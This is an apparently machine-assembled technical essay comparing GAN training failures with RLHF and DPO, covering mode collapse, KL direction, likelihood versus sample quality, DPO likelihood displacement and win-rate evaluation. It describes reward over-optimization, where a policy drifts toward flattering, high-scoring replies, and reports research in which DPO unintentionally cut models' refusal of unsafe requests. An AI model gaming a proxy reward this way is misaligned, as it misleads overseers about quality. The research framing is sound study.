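# What generative adversarial network research teaches about collapse in preference fine-tuning

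## How GANs and preference fine-tuning train a model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together to produce new examples of some kind of data, most often images. One network, the generator, makes samples. The other, the discriminator, learns to tell those samples from real data, and its output is used to train the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. GANs soon became known for producing sharp images and for being very hard to train. Generators produced only a few kinds of image, or training cycled without converging, and researchers had no reliable metric for comparing models.

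Preference fine-tuning was developed after GANs and is mostly used on language models. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text, collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), popularized by ChatGPT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler alternative. Models tuned in these ways can lose variety, break down during training, or score higher on a measure that no longer tracks quality. These problems look much like those of GANs. Whether a decade of GAN research offers lessons for preference fine-tuning depends on how similar the two methods are in what they optimize.

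### The adversarial game

The generator G is a function that turns random noise z, drawn from some simple fixed distribution, into a sample G(z). Call the distribution of its samples p_model, and the distribution behind the real examples p_data. The discriminator D takes an image x and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Formally, there is one quantity, V, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

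V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E_data is an average over real images, and E_noise is an average over noise inputs. V is high when D(x) is near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones.

Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. Each point x then contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_model(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. For positive numbers a and b, the expression a log y + b log(1 − y) has the slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b), and that is its maximum. The best possible discriminator is therefore

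D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x))

If pictures of cats on sofas make up 3% of the real data and 1% of the generator's output, D* for such a picture is 0.75. The odds, D*/(1 − D*), are 3 to 1, which is the ratio p_data/p_model. A classifier trained only on the labels "real" and "generated" therefore estimates the ratio of two densities, though nobody can write down either of them. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) describes this estimate as the key approximation that sets GANs apart from rival generative models. The generator makes too little of something when the ratio is above 1 and too much when it is below 1.

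Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_model, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The game therefore has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator returns ½ for every input. The proof that training reaches this solution assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that each update changes p_model directly. It does not cover actual training, which changes network weights a little at a time. In the 2014 experiments, each network took one step per turn.

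Using V as the generator's loss also causes a practical problem. Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Write its output as D = σ(s), where s is a raw score and the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so at D = 0.001 the generator's gradient has almost vanished, just when the generator has the most to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)), whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.999 in the same case. This non-saturating loss became the usual choice. It keeps the game's fixed point, but the two networks no longer optimize the same quantity in opposite directions. Goodfellow justifies the loss in his tutorial only by the need for a usable gradient.

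### Learning from comparisons

In preference fine-tuning the raw material is a prompt x with two answers, of which a person (or, often now, another model) has picked one. Write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the other. To turn such choices into something a model can learn from, practitioners usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r(x, y) and the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the gap:

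P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

Here σ is the logistic function again, which makes each answer's chance of winning proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If two answers have equal scores, judges choose each one 50% of the time. With a lead of 1, they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a lead of 2, 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

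A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. The common design is a language model with one extra layer, which converts the internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Its loss, averaged over the collected comparisons, is

L_RM = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

and it falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. Like the discriminator's loss, this is the ordinary log-loss of a two-way classifier. The training data differ: half of what a discriminator learns from is the generator's latest output, whereas a reward model in the standard recipe learns once, from a fixed collection of pairs. For a sense of scale, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model behind the standard recipe, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

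That last stage adjusts the policy, π, which is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and over answers sampled from the policy. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model made before preference fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. In practice, the training code subtracts β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled answer. With β = 0.1, an answer that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.3 points of reward.

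Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since reward alone would favour collapse onto single high-scoring answers. They also explain why this stage needs reinforcement learning. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and no gradient can pass from the score back through the choice of a token. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead sample answers, score them, and raise the probability of those that did well. The same algorithms can be used without preferences in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker marks each answer right or wrong and this mark replaces the reward model's score.

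DPO leaves out both the separate reward model and the sampling. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the policy is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward. Rafailov and colleagues read that relation backwards. If each reward function has a best policy, then each policy is the best one for some reward function, and that function is r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is impractical to compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy:

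L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, with β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.139 and the loss drops to 0.626. The update also weights each pair, most heavily when the policy currently ranks the two answers in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weight, the model could degenerate.

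An optimal GAN discriminator's raw score is log(p_data/p_model), and DPO's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). Both use the logarithm of a probability ratio, but the GAN ratio compares the model with real data, while the DPO ratio compares it with an earlier version of itself.

### The two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and much of the argument about lost variety turns on its direction. For a target distribution p and a model q,

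forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero when the model's distribution q equals the target distribution p, and positive otherwise. The forward version averages over the target, so it grows large where the target has probability and the model has hardly any. The reverse version averages over the model's output, so it grows large where the model produces outputs that have almost no probability under the target. Regions where the model has no probability add nothing to the reverse version.

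The standard illustration, which Goodfellow's tutorial uses, fits a single Gaussian to a target curve with two humps. As a numerical example, we can compare two candidate fits to a target with equal humps of width 1, centred at −3 and +3.

| Single Gaussian q | Forward KL(p‖q) | Reverse KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: centre 0, width 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow: centre 3, width 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

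Forward KL is much lower for the wide curve, which covers both humps but puts about 28 times the true density at the midpoint, where real examples are rare. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve, at only log 2, or 0.69, even though that curve misses half of the target. A narrow curve on the other hump would have the same reverse KL. The contrast between the two directions is sharpest when the model lacks the capacity to fit the target, because a model that can match p exactly has the same optimum in either direction.

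Training a language model uses both directions. Pretraining maximizes the likelihood of text, which amounts to minimizing forward KL from the data to the model. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL, with the reference model in place of p. This penalty is large when the policy produces text to which the reference model gives very low probability, but it can be fairly small when the policy abandons answers the reference model would give. For example, a policy that drops answers holding half of the reference model's probability on a prompt, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, incurs a penalty of β log 2.

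### Three meanings of collapse

People in both fields say that a model "collapsed", and they may mean any of three things.

One form of collapse is loss of variety, or mode collapse. A mode is a peak in the distribution, representing one kind of output the model should produce. In a GAN, mode collapse happens when the generator maps many different noise inputs to the same output. Goodfellow describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, with many images sharing the same colours or textures, or showing the same dog from different angles. In a language model, mode collapse means that the policy gives nearly the same answer every time it is asked.

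In a training breakdown, quality or reward suddenly falls during the run, or the run never converges. GAN training is prone to this because an update that improves one network can undo the other's progress.

Over-optimization is harder to notice because the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for peaks and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimized policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is only a proxy for what people want.

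The literature does not consistently distinguish between lost variety, training breakdown and over-optimization. Goodfellow treats mode collapse as probably the most common harmful form of non-convergence, and reproduces a toy experiment in which both happen together. The generator produces one hump at a time and moves to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one. Lambert describes over-optimized output as nonsense, with repeated phrases or sudden switches of language, which could also fairly be called a breakdown. It is safer to distinguish the three by how they are measured. Lost variety shows when many sampled outputs are compared with each other, breakdown shows in the course of a training run, and over-optimization shows only against a judgement of quality that was not used in training. A policy could train smoothly and then give the same excellent answer to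 a prompt every time, which would be lost variety without the other two problems. A policy could also drift into long, flattering replies that score well and vary widely in wording, which would be over-optimization without lost variety.

### How far the comparison goes

Researchers were already discussing connections between GANs and reinforcement learning in 2016. Goodfellow's tutorial from that year says that the generator learns by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". The generator produces a sample and gets a reward for it, rather than being shown the correct output for each noise input, and it receives information about the real data only through the discriminator. Each sample is a separate episode with a single reward. RLHF usually works the same way, treating a complete answer to a prompt as one action and giving it one score.

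Goodfellow identified two differences between training a GAN's generator and traditional reinforcement learning. First, the generator's update can use the gradient of the reward as well as its value. For an image, the gradient includes the direction in which each pixel should change. Second, the reward function keeps changing because the discriminator learns in response to the generator. Standard RLHF is closer to traditional reinforcement learning in both respects. Its policy update uses only the value of the reward, because text is discrete, and its reward function is normally fixed.

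In the same year, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) made the connection formal in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*. They recast the GAN as an actor-critic method, a form of reinforcement learning in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) learns to predict their reward. In their construction, an action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and the reward is 1 if the image was real. The actor cannot affect this reward, but the critic can still learn which features correlate with it. The actor shifts its images towards those features, and the critic then learns to value them less, which produces the adversarial behaviour. An RLHF policy, by contrast, can change its reward by changing its answers.

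Inverse reinforcement learning is a closer match. It infers a reward function that would explain demonstrations of good behaviour. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), Finn, Christiano and colleagues considered a GAN whose generator has a computable density and built that density into the discriminator. Training the discriminator then fits a cost function to the demonstrations, exactly as one established algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning does. The generator's loss becomes the average cost minus the entropy, or spread, of its output. With the sign reversed, that is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. Ho and Ermon drew a third link, to imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert. According to the summary in *Calibrating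 Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), they showed that the GAN formulation follows from a particular constraint on the reward function.

Those results concern idealized or modified GANs. Preference fine-tuning as developers actually practise it departs from a GAN in several further ways.

Developers usually fit the reward model to comparisons, freeze it, and then train the policy against it. Only the policy is learning at that stage, so there is no two-player equilibrium to find. However, the frozen reward model also can't adapt when the policy starts producing text unlike anything in the comparisons. There are exceptions. For example, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) updates a discriminator alongside a language model.

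A language model policy assigns a probability to each successive token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The KL penalty and the DPO loss both use this probability. An ordinary GAN generator produces samples but not their probabilities. To estimate how probable held-out data was under their generators, Goodfellow and colleagues had to place a small Gaussian on every generated sample and add the Gaussians up, a method they described as noisy and poor in high dimensions.

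GANs and RLHF also start from different models. A GAN typically begins with random weights and has to learn any variety in its output during training. The policy in RLHF begins as a capable pretrained model that can already answer most prompts in many ways, which Lambert gives as the reason for limiting how far it drifts. When a policy produces only a few kinds of answer, researchers can check whether the reference model produced the missing kinds.

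GANs and preference fine-tuning perhaps differ most in their targets. A GAN at its equilibrium reproduces the proportions of its training data, so a missing kind of image is an error by that standard. Preference fine-tuning doesn't aim to reproduce the proportions of its data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The target of RLHF depends on the reward model, the reference model and β together, and some narrowing of the output is intended.

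## Likelihood and sample quality can come apart

By 2015, researchers working on image generators knew that a model could have a very high average log-likelihood and still produce terrible samples. They had relied on this measure, which is the mean logarithm of the probability (for images, the density) that a model gives to real examples kept out of its training. A similar test seems natural for preference fine-tuning, because researchers can compute the probability that a language model gives any answer, and the answers people preferred should become more probable if training works.

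### A noise generator with a good likelihood

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, present a simple case, which they credit to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. Take a model p with an excellent likelihood and a model q that produces white noise. Now build a mixture that uses p for 1% of its images and q for the other 99%. Almost everything it produces is noise. But its density at any image x is at least 0.01 p(x), so

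log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100

The mixture therefore loses at most log 100 per image, or 4.61 nats (the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithms are natural). This limit doesn't depend on image size, while the differences between models grow with the number of pixels. Even for images of 32 by 32 pixels, those differences can reach thousands of nats, so the mixture could easily score higher than a decent model despite producing mostly noise.

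The same calculation applies to text, where 4.61 nats spread over a 500-token answer is 0.0092 nats per token. Language-model researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, and the mixture would raise a perplexity of 10 to at most 10.09. For a one-token answer, the bound is the full 4.61 nats per token, so the damage is easiest to miss when answers are long.

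Language models usually continue a prompt, which complicates this example. Suppose the mixture chooses between p and q once, for the prompt and the answer together. After text x, the weight on the good model p is σ(log p(x) − log q(x) − log 99). If q picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token has a negative log-likelihood of 10.8 nats under q, against perhaps 3 under a good model. One token of sensible prompt then raises the weight on p from 1% to 96%, and a second raises it above 99.99%. A chatbot would produce noise only if it chose between p and q again after reading the prompt, with the weight on p reset to 1%. Theis and colleagues make the same point about images, where the mixture is useless for generating pictures but still good at filling in the missing part of one.

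A model can also produce good samples but have a poor likelihood. A lookup table of training images with imperceptible noise added produces convincing pictures but assigns almost no density to new ones. The equivalent in language is a policy that outputs one of a few excellent stored answers and gives every other good answer a probability near zero. Theis and colleagues then combine the two constructions by replacing the white noise in the mixture with stored images. This makes 99% of the samples look real, and again lowers the log-likelihood by no more than 4.61 nats.

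They also found that the small-Gaussian estimate Goodfellow and colleagues had used for GANs has a serious fault, which is that it can score a crude model above the true distribution. On handwritten digits, a crude clustering model scored 313 nats, samples from the true distribution scored 243, and a GAN scored 225.

### The same network trained in two ways

Nobody would build a mixture like this in practice, so the next question is whether ordinary training also separates likelihood from sample quality. This is difficult to test on a standard GAN because its generator has no computable density. In 2017 two groups solved the problem with a normalizing flow, a network that can be run backwards from an image to the noise that produces it. The image's log-density is the log-density of that noise plus a correction for how much the network stretches or squeezes space. Researchers can train such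 a network by maximum likelihood or as a GAN's generator, and measure its exact likelihood in both cases.

Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, tried both, along with a hybrid that adds a log-likelihood term to the GAN objective. For adversarial training they used a Wasserstein GAN, in which a critic replaces the discriminator and estimates a distance between the real and generated distributions. These are their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs:

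| Training | Inception score (higher is better) | Negative log-likelihood, bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 |
| Adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 |
| Hybrid | 3.90 | 4.21 |

The Inception score is higher when a pretrained classifier can label the generated images confidently and the images cover many labels. Adversarial training nearly doubled this score, but the generator with the best samples gave real photographs less probability than uniform noise would. It needed more than 8 bits per dimension, the amount needed by a model that treats all 256 values of every pixel as equally likely. Its likelihood worsened during training while its samples improved. The loss was about the same on training and validation images, which is evidence against memorization as the cause.

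On handwritten digits, however, the hybrid had both the best sample score (9.37, against 9.24 for adversarial training and 7.42 for maximum likelihood) and the best log-likelihood (3,343 nats, against 1,604 for adversarial training and 3,335 for maximum likelihood). The two goals can be compatible, at least on easy data. The sample score is also only a proxy. Grover and colleagues found that a simple mixture of Gaussians could beat their GANs on both measures.

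Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, ran a similar experiment on faces and examined why the likelihood was so poor. Their adversarially trained generator produced more coherent faces than the one trained by maximum likelihood, but it too assigned real faces a lower likelihood than a uniform distribution would. All 19,867 validation images had low probability, so a few unusual photographs could not explain the poor average. The generator's own samples had a negative log-density of −1.12 bits per dimension, which is possible because a density can exceed 1. The generator had concentrated its output in an extremely thin region of image space. Real faces fell just outside that region, and the critic had not learned to detect the difference.

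A language model can't fail in quite this way, because tokens are discrete and no answer can have a probability above 1, so the model can't concentrate probability in infinitely thin regions. But the experiments show that a model's likelihood can get much worse when its training objective doesn't include likelihood. Unlike a GAN's loss, the DPO loss is built entirely from likelihoods, so it might seem safer.

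### Why DPO can lower both probabilities

The DPO loss for one pair of answers is −log σ(β(a − b)), where a = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start of training, and b is the corresponding change for the dispreferred answer. The loss depends only on the gap a − b, so it stays the same if a and b rise or fall by the same amount.

In the earlier example with β = 0.1, doubling the probability of y_w and halving that of y_l gave a loss of 0.626. Suppose training instead halves the probability of y_w and cuts that of y_l to a tenth. The gap is now log 5, or 1.61, and the loss is 0.616. The loss is lower than in the first case, even though the model now gives the preferred answer half as often as it did before training. Since all probabilities must sum to 1, other answers have gained the probability that these two lost, and the loss for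 this pair does not include those answers.

This shows that both probabilities may fall, but not why they would. If training could adjust each answer's log-probability separately, the gradient would push a up exactly as hard as it pushed b down. In a neural network the answers share weights. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to those weights. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

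‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

This is negative when the two gradients overlap strongly and g_l is the longer. Lowering the likelihood of the dispreferred answer then lowers that of the preferred answer too. Similar answers tend to have overlapping gradients, and preference datasets contain many similar answers. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pair from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, whose preferred and dispreferred answers are both "Female." It reports a positive overlap for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, using a Llama 3-8B model before preference tuning.

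### Where the probability goes

Several groups had noticed preferred answers losing probability under DPO and attributed this to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the supervised training that usually comes first. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement and tested it with almost none of those factors present. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. After one pass of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and any notable gains in probability by tokens with a different meaning from the preferred one.

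| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Different meanings that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

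In the largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, the probability went to other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" without the capital or with a space in front. Razin and colleagues describe such cases as benign. The smaller fall, when the model was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", was harmful because some of the probability moved to "No" and "Never". A chart of the preferred answer's likelihood would make the benign case look worse than the harmful one. The effect also appeared when the researchers skipped the supervised training, and when they replaced DPO with a related method.

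Their explanation starts from the last step of a language model. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector. A token's score is the inner product of its output vector and the hidden state, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred token's, which raises the score of any token whose output vector points the same way.

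A toy example with one dimension makes this concrete. Suppose that output vectors are just positions on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training prefers "No" to "Never", and the difference between them is −1 − (−2) = +1. The hidden state therefore moves towards agreement. After a step of size 1, with the output vectors held fixed, the probabilities change like this:

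| Token | Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (dispreferred) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Training increased the ratio that the loss rewards, taking "No" from 17 times as likely as "Never" to about 46 times, but it also made the opposite answer nearly as likely as the preferred one. Real output vectors have thousands of dimensions, but they tend to encode meaning along linear directions. When two answers share most of their meaning, subtracting one's vector from the other's cancels the shared part, and the remainder can point in almost any direction.

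For answers of many tokens, the hidden states along the way matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Add up the hidden states over the preferred answer to get H_w, do the same for the dispreferred answer to get H_l, and then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient expression above with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the preferred answer's log-probability will fall. The derivation assumes that training can adjust hidden states freely and takes very small steps, so it needed an empirical check. The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Ranking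 the pairs by how many edits would turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to other answers, and a reward model settled ties. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, so most training pairs ranked one refusal above another. On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on test prompts were similar. The data did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness does not explain the decline.

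### Remedies

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the collapse in refusals. Razin and colleagues prevented it by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores (the raw score tends to be high when the dispreferred answer is longer). Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is drastic, though many of the discarded pairs carried little information about safety.

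Another approach adds a supervised term to the loss, −λ log π(y_w|x), which rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. The Flow-GAN hybrid uses the same idea, adding a likelihood term to an objective that would otherwise let likelihood drift. In the refusal experiment, the supervised term also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. A likelihood term can keep the probability of preferred answers from falling, but it doesn't remove the misleading comparison that pushes it down.

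DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies the dispreferred answer's term by a factor f slightly below 1, so the loss becomes −log σ(β(a − f·b)). Lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount now increases the loss. However, the gap between the answers is smaller, and the model ranks fewer test pairs correctly. When f was set above 1, at 1.05, a Llama 3-8B model soon produced unreadable text.

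Their experiments also show that the likelihood of preferred answers is only loosely related to quality. They trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its perplexity on preferred answers from the test set. Perplexity was 18.996 with ordinary DPO and 4.475 with DPO-Shift at f = 0.95, a difference of 1.45 nats per token. That is over 150 times the largest drop in log-likelihood that the noise mixture could cause for a 500-token answer. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions graded by GPT-4o, DPO scored 6.513 and DPO-Shift 6.444. Scores at neighbouring values of f differ by as much as 0.3, so the two methods performed about equally well. With f = 0.5, which keeps the preferred answers even more probable, the score fell to 6.118.

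Yang and colleagues report a clearer win for DPO-Shift when a judge model compared answers side by side. But the judge received the dataset's reference answer, with instructions to consider closeness to it as well as general quality. This favors a model that gives reference answers a high likelihood, so the result is weak evidence that raising likelihood improves answers.

### Win rate as the measure

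If the likelihood of preferred answers is a poor guide, developers need another way to choose between models. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that preference data alone supports only one kind of measure, win rate, which is the probability that the model's answer beats one from a chosen opponent, averaged over prompts.

Their proof assumes that a measure must meet two requirements. First, when the model and its opponent each give one fixed answer to one prompt, the measure must rise with the chance that judges prefer the model's answer. Second, when the model gives several answers, the measure must weight each by how often the model gives it, and must weight prompts and the opponent's answers by their frequency too. Only win rate, or a version of it that first rescales the preference probabilities with an increasing function, meets both requirements. The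 likelihood of preferred answers fails because it scores answers from a dataset, even if the model almost never produces them.

If the good model beats its opponent 60% of the time and noise never does, the noise mixture wins only 0.6% of the time, even though its log-likelihood is at most 0.0092 nats per token lower than the good model's.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that lowering the DPO loss does not necessarily raise the win rate. An update can rank the dataset's answers better while shifting probability to bad answers outside the dataset, as happens in likelihood displacement. Sampling fresh answers throughout training would not fully solve the problem, because DPO's loss measures how well the policy's probability ratios predict the judges' choices. A policy can predict those choices well without often producing answers the judges like. They advise choosing when to stop DPO training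 by win rate instead of validation loss.

Optimizing win rate directly doesn't necessarily give the best model. RLHF roughly does this, if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and we ignore the KL penalty. Zhang and Ranganath tested it with Pythia-2.8b, a small language model, and a judge model whose preferences they treated as the truth. RLHF fell well short of the win rates that its target distribution implied. Weakening the penalty should have raised the win rate steadily, but on one dataset it went from 54.6% to 69.4%, 63.9% and 70.5% as β, the penalty's weight, fell from 1 to 0.001. Replacing the learned reward model with the true judge made the results worse. How far the optimizer had reduced its training loss predicted the win rate better than β or the choice of reward estimate did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF has the better objective but DPO is easier to optimize.

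Win rate exposes the noise mixture immediately but cannot detect mode collapse. For a given prompt, it is the average of each answer's chance of winning, weighted by how often the policy gives that answer. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so a policy that always gives the single best answer scores at least as well as any varied one. Likelihood penalizes a model heavily for leaving out good answers but only slightly for adding bad ones, so neither measure can replace the other. Win rate also depends on the quality of its judge.

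### What carries over from GANs

Theis and colleagues concluded that a generative model needs testing on the task it is for, and this advice applies to preference fine-tuning with little change. Developers using DPO who watch only the loss, or only the probability of preferred answers, can miss that a model has stopped refusing dangerous requests. They can also be alarmed when the probability of a preferred answer falls only because the model has switched from "Yes" to "yes".

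Displacement has no real counterpart in GANs. The likelihood that an adversarially trained generator assigns to real data can also fall during training, as Grover and colleagues saw, but that is because the GAN objective scores only samples and has no term for the probability of real data. DPO's objective does include the probabilities of the example answers, but it constrains only their ratio, and comparing similar answers moves probability elsewhere.

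GAN training also has a safeguard that standard DPO lacks. The discriminator is continually trained on the generator's current output, so if the generator starts making a new kind of bad image, the discriminator can learn to reject it. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy. If probability shifts to an answer outside a pair, training won't correct this unless that answer appears in other pairs. RLHF does sample from its policy, so if the reward model gives the bad answer a low score, training can make that answer less likely.

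### Where likelihood still predicts ability

Likelihood is still useful for language models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of pretraining loss, the average negative log-likelihood of unseen text before any fine-tuning. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining loss is the key to understanding progress in AI and proposes it as a common measure for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

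Abilities improved as the loss fell. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. All of these models came from one developer, and other parts of their training improved over the same years, so we can't isolate the effect of the loss. Still, this pattern would be surprising if likelihood were unrelated to quality.

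Theis and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which image models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. All of those models had been trained to maximize likelihood, and Theis and colleagues suggested that the correlation might vanish among models with different objectives. Pretrained language models also share one objective. A model that produced noise 99% of the time could have a respectable loss, but likelihood training slightly favors removing the noise.

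Later stages of training use other objectives, and there the correlation weakens, as Theis and colleagues expected. Replying to Pachocki in December, Anthropic's chief science officer agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but pointed out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights his comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives another of Kaplan's examples: GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

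## Does the choice of divergence cause mode collapse?

Researchers in both fields have blamed lost variety on the direction of the KL divergence, because reverse KL only lightly penalizes a model for ignoring part of its target. Switching to forward KL did not solve the problem in GANs. It has had mixed results in preference fine-tuning, partly because studies that report on "forward KL" compare different pairs of distributions and sample from different sources.

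### Changing the divergence in GANs

With an optimal discriminator, the original GAN objective minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which behaves somewhat more like reverse KL than forward KL. Many researchers, including Goodfellow, once believed that this explained why GANs made sharp images while variational autoencoders, generative models trained with a forward KL objective, made blurry ones. The resemblance to reverse KL also seemed to explain missing modes, since a model can avoid unrealistic images by making only a few kinds of image.

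In 2016 Nowozin and colleagues introduced f-GAN, a form of GAN training that can minimize many divergences, including forward KL. Goodfellow reports that generators trained to minimize forward KL still made sharp images and produced only a few modes.

It may seem odd that a GAN can minimize forward KL at all, since its generator has no computable density. Goodfellow's tutorial describes one way to do it. Hold the optimal discriminator's estimate of p_data/p_model fixed, and train the generator to maximize the average of that ratio over generated samples. The gradient is then

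Σ p_model(x) · [p_data(x)/p_model(x)] · ∇log p_model(x) = Σ p_data(x) ∇log p_model(x)

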